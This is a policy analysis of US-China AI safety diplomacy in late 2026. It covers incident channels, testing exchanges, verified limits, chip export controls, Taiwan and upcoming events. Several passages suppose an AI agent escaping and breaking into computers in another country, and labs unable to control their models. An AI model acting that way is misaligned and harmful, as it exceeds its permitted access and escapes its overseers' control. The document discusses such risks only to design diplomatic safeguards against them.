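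Level 1, regular meetings, would require the least change. After the New York talks in September, the two sides agreed to meet again about AI but set no date, place or format, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Geneva meeting had also ended without a date for the next one. If the two sides set the next date and named the chairs at the end of each session, a government that wanted to stay away would have to cancel, rather than let the talks lapse quietly as they did after 2024.

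The meetings would also have to continue through disputes over other issues. Beijing would have to treat AI as it treated trade in 2022, when it kept trade channels open after Pelosi's visit to Taipei. Washington would have to keep talking about AI even if trade talks broke down. The agenda can stay modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

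### A working incident channel

Paul Triolo told VOA that to set up an incident channel, each government would first need to legally require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job.

The United States appears to have no national reporting duty of this kind. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office and are usually due within 15 days. An AI agent loose in a Chinese power grid could do most of its damage in the first hour. China is somewhat closer to meeting the condition, because its internet regulator has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025. But that rule is mainly about harm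 to an operator's own network, so it might not cover an agent that left the network to attack someone else's.

In New York, Bessent proposed a threshold for notification that did not reach the September texts. The two countries would tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, Stanciuc reports. But each government would decide for itself what counts, and Washington might not have counted the break-in at Hugging Face, a private company. A list of examples would work better. It could require a call whenever an AI agent from one country enters computers in the other without permission, whatever the damage. For incidents that involve nuclear command systems, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the news to reach both leaders quickly.

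A low threshold also has a drawback. Each call means admitting a failure, so a government that has to call every week will start looking for reasons not to.

The two governments would then have to decide who staffs the channel. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers "who sits at each end" one of the real questions. Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutes. The obvious American candidate, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls. Chinese engineers might hesitate to describe a failure in detail to colleagues of the officials who write those controls.

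Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. An honest report might reveal an unknown software flaw that the agent had used to break in, which the other country's spies could then use. The governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a short form that gives the time of the escape, the systems at risk and how defenders can recognise the agent's traffic, but not the model or its methods.

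Such a form would partly address a concern raised by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted in The Straits Times, that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an AI intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Neither government could prove its intentions over the phone, but if Washington said it would shut the agent down at noon and gave Beijing the means to spot it, Chinese engineers could check whether the attack stopped then.

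None of this depends on who governs Taiwan, but a dispute over Taiwan could determine whether the line is open when it is needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing would have to promise to answer the AI line even after it had suspended other contacts. The September summit offers a place to put that promise in writing, since the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

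### What each side could show the other

An exchange of testing practice, at level 3, depends on what each government can disclose without helping its rival. Singer, who compares testing a model to crash-testing a car, would share how the tests are organised but not the methods that draw dangerous knowledge out of a model. Applying that rule to each item gives roughly the following.

| What one country might disclose | What the other could do with it | Safe to share? |
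|---|---|---|
| How a company organises its red teams | Improve its own testing | Yes |
| Which dangers it tests for, and which result delays a release | Compare its own standards | Yes |
| Warnings about criminals who misuse models | Learn how the company spots misuse | Yes, with details removed |
| Results for a released model | Confirm what it could mostly test itself | Yes |
| Results for an unreleased model | Learn how far ahead the other country is | Probably not |
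| Test questions and successful attack prompts | Train or attack a model | No |

The first four rows alone would make a useful agreement. Some evidence also suggests that specialists in the two countries find the same dangers when they work separately. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called its results similar to his company's. Neither laboratory needed access to the other's models to get these results. Singer also wants the US government to work closely with American developers before any exchange, because they know best which details would reveal sensitive information.

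The third row is close to something Washington has considered. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. If an American company blocked a criminal gang from using its model to build a computer worm, and the gang then tried a Chinese model, a warning would help the Chinese developer without harming the American company.

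Bessent's goal for the talks is more ambitious. In May he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, Domino Theory reports. American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers, so they would have to guard against theft, while Chinese companies that let anyone download their models would have to change how they do business. Beijing is therefore likely to see this as containment unless Washington accepts a narrower rule, such as delaying the release of open-weight models that fail an agreed test for biological weapons.

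For level 3, the suspicion of containment has to ease more than the dispute over Taiwan does. Washington could help by choosing tests it has not classified and promising not to use the results to justify import bans, and Beijing could send engineers. The chip controls could stay, although each new control would make Washington's promise harder to believe.

### Limits that both sides could check

Level 4, verified limits, would require a change in political will before better verification methods could help much. Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. The day after the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military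 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the administration sees that lead as a defence, it has little reason to agree to limit it.

A serious accident could change that, as could evidence from American laboratories that they cannot control their own next models. Even then the two governments would disagree about where to set the limit. Beijing would refuse to freeze development at its current level because China would stay behind. If the ceiling were above today's best models, the United States would reach it first and have to wait while China caught up, so Washington would refuse. They could agree only if Beijing feared the technology more than staying behind, or Washington feared it more than losing its lead.

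Taiwan matters more at this level than at level 3. Each country would want to exempt the computing power its armed forces might need in a war over the island, and an exempt military data centre is the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

Progress on method may come from US efforts to enforce export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 30 November Nvidia said it would make certain cloud companies outside the United States use its own tracking software, although the industry had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A treaty could later use such tools. But in 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia over a mere proposal for tracking, and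 it will trust location checks even less if they start as a way to enforce US export controls.

### Trading chips for safety

If an agreement requires Beijing to give something up, Washington may have to offer something in return, and people most often suggest access to chips. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for an AI safety pact. Domino Theory quotes him calling the controls "an act of aggression" that did not stop China from building powerful AI.

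There is some tension in this argument, because if the controls have failed, Beijing should not concede much to have them lifted. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman who opposes new chip laws, offers some evidence of failure. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That figure doesn't measure the chips' quality, and Bessent thinks that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Mallaby could reply that the controls make AI more expensive for China without stopping it. This seems about right, given how strongly Beijing protested in November, and it would mean that relief from the controls has real but limited value.

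It is less clear what technology Washington could offer. Eastland reports that China ordered few H200 chips and that Nvidia has stopped selling them there under licence, so the H200 no longer works as a concession. Beijing would presumably ask for Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer, or for chipmaking machines. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwells.

Timing is also a problem, because China could keep a shipment of chips after abandoning its safety promises. Washington could reduce this risk by letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad instead, under licences it renewed every few months only while Beijing kept its promises. Beijing might well refuse, because Washington could then cut off access in any quarrel, including one over Taiwan.

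Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, rejects trading chips for safety outright, as Washington did in 2024. He thinks both countries now accept that the most extreme risks are real and have their own reasons to manage them. If so, Washington would be giving Beijing chips to do what it already wants to do. This argument is convincing for incident calls and shared testing practice, but much less so for verified limits, which would require China to give up something it wants. Singer does not propose such limits, and he considers a grand bargain to calm the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Mallaby's trade of chips for safety makes sense only for an agreement more demanding than any Singer has in mind.

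### Whether an American lead helps

Chris McGuire would pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls to "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". According to Domino Theory, he thinks a large lead would let the United States write the AI rules it considers best and then push China to adopt them. He told a later panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

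It is hard to see why China would adopt those rules. For years Beijing has asked for an equal part in writing them, and a wider US lead might make it invest more in catching up instead of giving up the race. The former congressman in Townhall cites a precedent from 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles to keep the technology from China. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and sold them as free of American restrictions. He is arguing for one side, but he voted for the law himself.

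Anthropic makes a different case for the lead. In a policy memo in May, it argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products faster and test them less. It added that both governments might hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". Washington's reaction to DeepSeek in 2025 supports the point about regulation. But a lead does not produce caution by itself. Trump called off the signing of his order on AI security in May because he did not want to endanger the lead, and Thorbecke thinks American companies feel the fiercest pressure from one another. Anthropic would also profit from staying ahead, which is a reason to want better evidence for its argument.

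Bessent told CNBC in May that the discussions would probably be different if China were the one far ahead, Domino Theory reports. Chan agrees that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. But a lead does not seem to be enough to bring about talks, because the United States was also ahead throughout 2025, when the two governments held no AI talks. The lead also helps explain why the talks stay shallow, since Trump says he does not want to open it up.

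Singer's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. He wants talks about testing because he expects Chinese models to match the dangerous abilities of today's American models soon. If China were far behind, it would be a safer rival, but it would have no such models to test and so would be a less useful partner.

Triolo doubts that tighter controls and deeper safety talks can go together. He wrote that Anthropic's memo does not explain why safety engagement would survive "sharper competitive denial", and that describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes makes technical talks harder. The events of November only partly contradict him. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety three days after the rule on overseas data centres came out, but neither government has announced a session of technical experts since. Triolo was writing about technical dialogue, which is harder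 to hold during a dispute over chips than a meeting between presidents.

### Paying with Taiwan

Neither government has publicly proposed trading Taiwan for progress on AI, but Wang Yi's offer in April to "open up new space" for cooperation raises the possibility. Xi wants Washington to end arms sales to the island and publicly oppose its independence, according to Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher in *At Trump-Xi Summit, a Chance to Set the Terms on Taiwan*. Some American commentators have gone further and suggested a grand bargain or a new joint communiqué on Taiwan's status.

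A president could meet the second demand immediately, because the Taiwan Relations Act does not stop him from saying that he opposes Taiwanese independence. In Shenzhen, Trump kept to the older wording, that Washington does not support independence, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

Ending arms sales would be much harder. Under the 1979 law, the president and Congress decide what to sell "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan", which rules out considering what Beijing might offer on AI. Ronald Reagan also assured Taipei in 1982 that he had not set a date for ending the sales or agreed to consult Beijing about them. That assurance is policy, so a president can change it. The law sets no timetable, so Trump can delay a package for months, but a promise to end sales permanently would be hard to reconcile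 with the law.

Kuo and colleagues object that concessions would not satisfy Beijing. Concessions calm a dispute when both sides are defensive and misread each other, but Kuo and colleagues argue that Beijing wants unification and has nothing to fear from Taiwan's forces. It would therefore "move the goalposts" and find new provocations. They suspect that Beijing would not accept Taiwan having any arms for self-defence.

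The events of 2026 moderately support them. Washington held back the $14 billion arms package all year, and in September Xi still pressed Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence. But Beijing had made both demands before the May summit, so it did not add a new one after the arms were held back, and its November readout did not repeat the demand about arms.

One reason not to offer a concession on Taiwan in exchange for AI talks is that Beijing already says it wants the talks, and it agreed to the AI dialogue without any public American promise on Taiwan. A concession might improve relations in general, but it would not create a reporting law or define an incident, and Beijing could still break off the AI talks over the next dispute about the island.

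### Keeping AI risk out of the bargaining

Thorbecke would take AI risk out of all these trades. She argues that the talks should be kept separate from the rest of the economic contest and that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". The aim would be for each side to see what the other fears and how it is responding. She cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks self-interest will drive each government's decisions on safety. If leaders can't see what the other side is doing, he writes, they will assume that it is sacrificing safety to win the race.

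By Greer's account, the two governments kept export controls out of the New York talks, and five days later they had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. That is the best evidence that keeping the issues separate can work, at least for a short text.

Only the topics were separated, since Bessent leads the AI talks and was also behind the November chip rule. Different officials could run the AI talks, but the talks would then lose the attention that comes with the trade channel. The diplomats in Geneva, for example, had no trade business to settle, and nobody asked them to meet again. A reasonable compromise would leave Bessent and He Lifeng in charge and give the incident channel and the testing exchange to a standing group of specialists with no role in trade or export controls.

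Keeping export controls out of the talks stops working at level 4, because limits on computing power are limits on chips. A negotiator could not discuss how many chips each country may use for training while refusing to discuss how many the United States lets China buy.

### Whether September was the limit

McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. That is plausible, because the two countries compete hardest in the technology they are discussing. VOA reports that he still sees value in a dialogue that builds confidence and helps both governments understand the risks.

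The best evidence against McGuire comes from Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. After Shenzhen, he told reporters that the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, according to KJZZ. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, published by Mint, reports that he also told Fox News both leaders want regulations. He may have meant it, because a series of technology outages in the United States had just led him to replace the White House cyber director. If the guardrails turn into rules for companies in both countries, the relationship can support much more than McGuire thinks.

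Singer had made a more considered case for optimism in May, before the September results. He wrote that 2026 was a much better time for AI diplomacy than 2024 because China had begun to invest in AI safety and both sides could now talk about extreme risks. Both he and McGuire could be right, since Singer's argument is about what experts could usefully discuss and McGuire's is about what governments will accept. For now the record favours McGuire, as neither government appears to have published any details of the guardrails by early December.

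### The tests of the next two months

Four events between December and January should show more about which barrier matters. The first is the G20 summit in Miami this month, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. By July, American planners had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a backdrop for that meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). A written text on the guardrails, or named chairs for the AI dialogue, would be progress since September. Another round of warm remarks would fit McGuire's view.

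Trump's decision on the arms package may come soon after. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute said on 19 November that he expected no announcement for at least a month, and possibly not until after the G20. He called it "probably the most important issue to watch right now", according to Fakti.bg. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister thinks approval could be just a matter of time and that the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, will not affect it, NDTV reports. Trump also said in June that he would talk to Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, about the sale, and Taipei Times quotes him as saying "I'll always talk to him". A public call with Lai could anger Beijing even before any weapons were delivered.

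Congress is moving faster. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, has become slightly milder. An earlier version would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest would allow it with American permission.

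Regular talks on AI risk would require both governments to keep them going during disputes over Taiwan. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. A joint statement of principle may require less change. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the disputes over Taiwan and chip export controls remained unresolved. Binding limits on advanced AI would probably require the most change, because each side would need a way to verify the other's compliance without exposing sensitive technology, and China might seek looser chip controls in return.

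Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, but Congress has done so every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings expects Trump to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The White House can still lobby for changes at this stage, and last year Nvidia got a similar measure removed with White House backing.

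If the bills pass, they will make Mallaby's trade much harder. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, making it harder for future presidents to loosen them. Xi would have less reason to make concessions for chips that the president could not deliver on his own. Beijing had already denounced the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

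The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Until then, China is suspending a 24% tariff on American goods and keeping a 10% one, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*. China has warned that it may change this if Trump uses another law to replace the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. Washington complains that China has been slow to buy farm goods and deliver rare earths. Bessent told He Lifeng in early November that progress "depends on concrete results", according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*.

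The truce also covers technology. Under it, Washington has suspended a rule that would extend its export controls to affiliates of companies already on its lists, according to Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. If the truce lapsed, the tariffs and that rule could return together, and He Lifeng and Bessent would have to deal with both while running the AI dialogue.

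How much these events reveal depends on their order. If the chip bills become law in December and the arms package stays on hold, observers will have a few weeks to see how Beijing treats the AI dialogue after a major technology dispute alone. An arms sale while the truce is secure would let them see how it responds to a dispute over Taiwan alone. If Trump approves the weapons in January just as the truce runs out, Beijing could suspend the AI talks for either reason, and its own explanation would be the main evidence of which one mattered.
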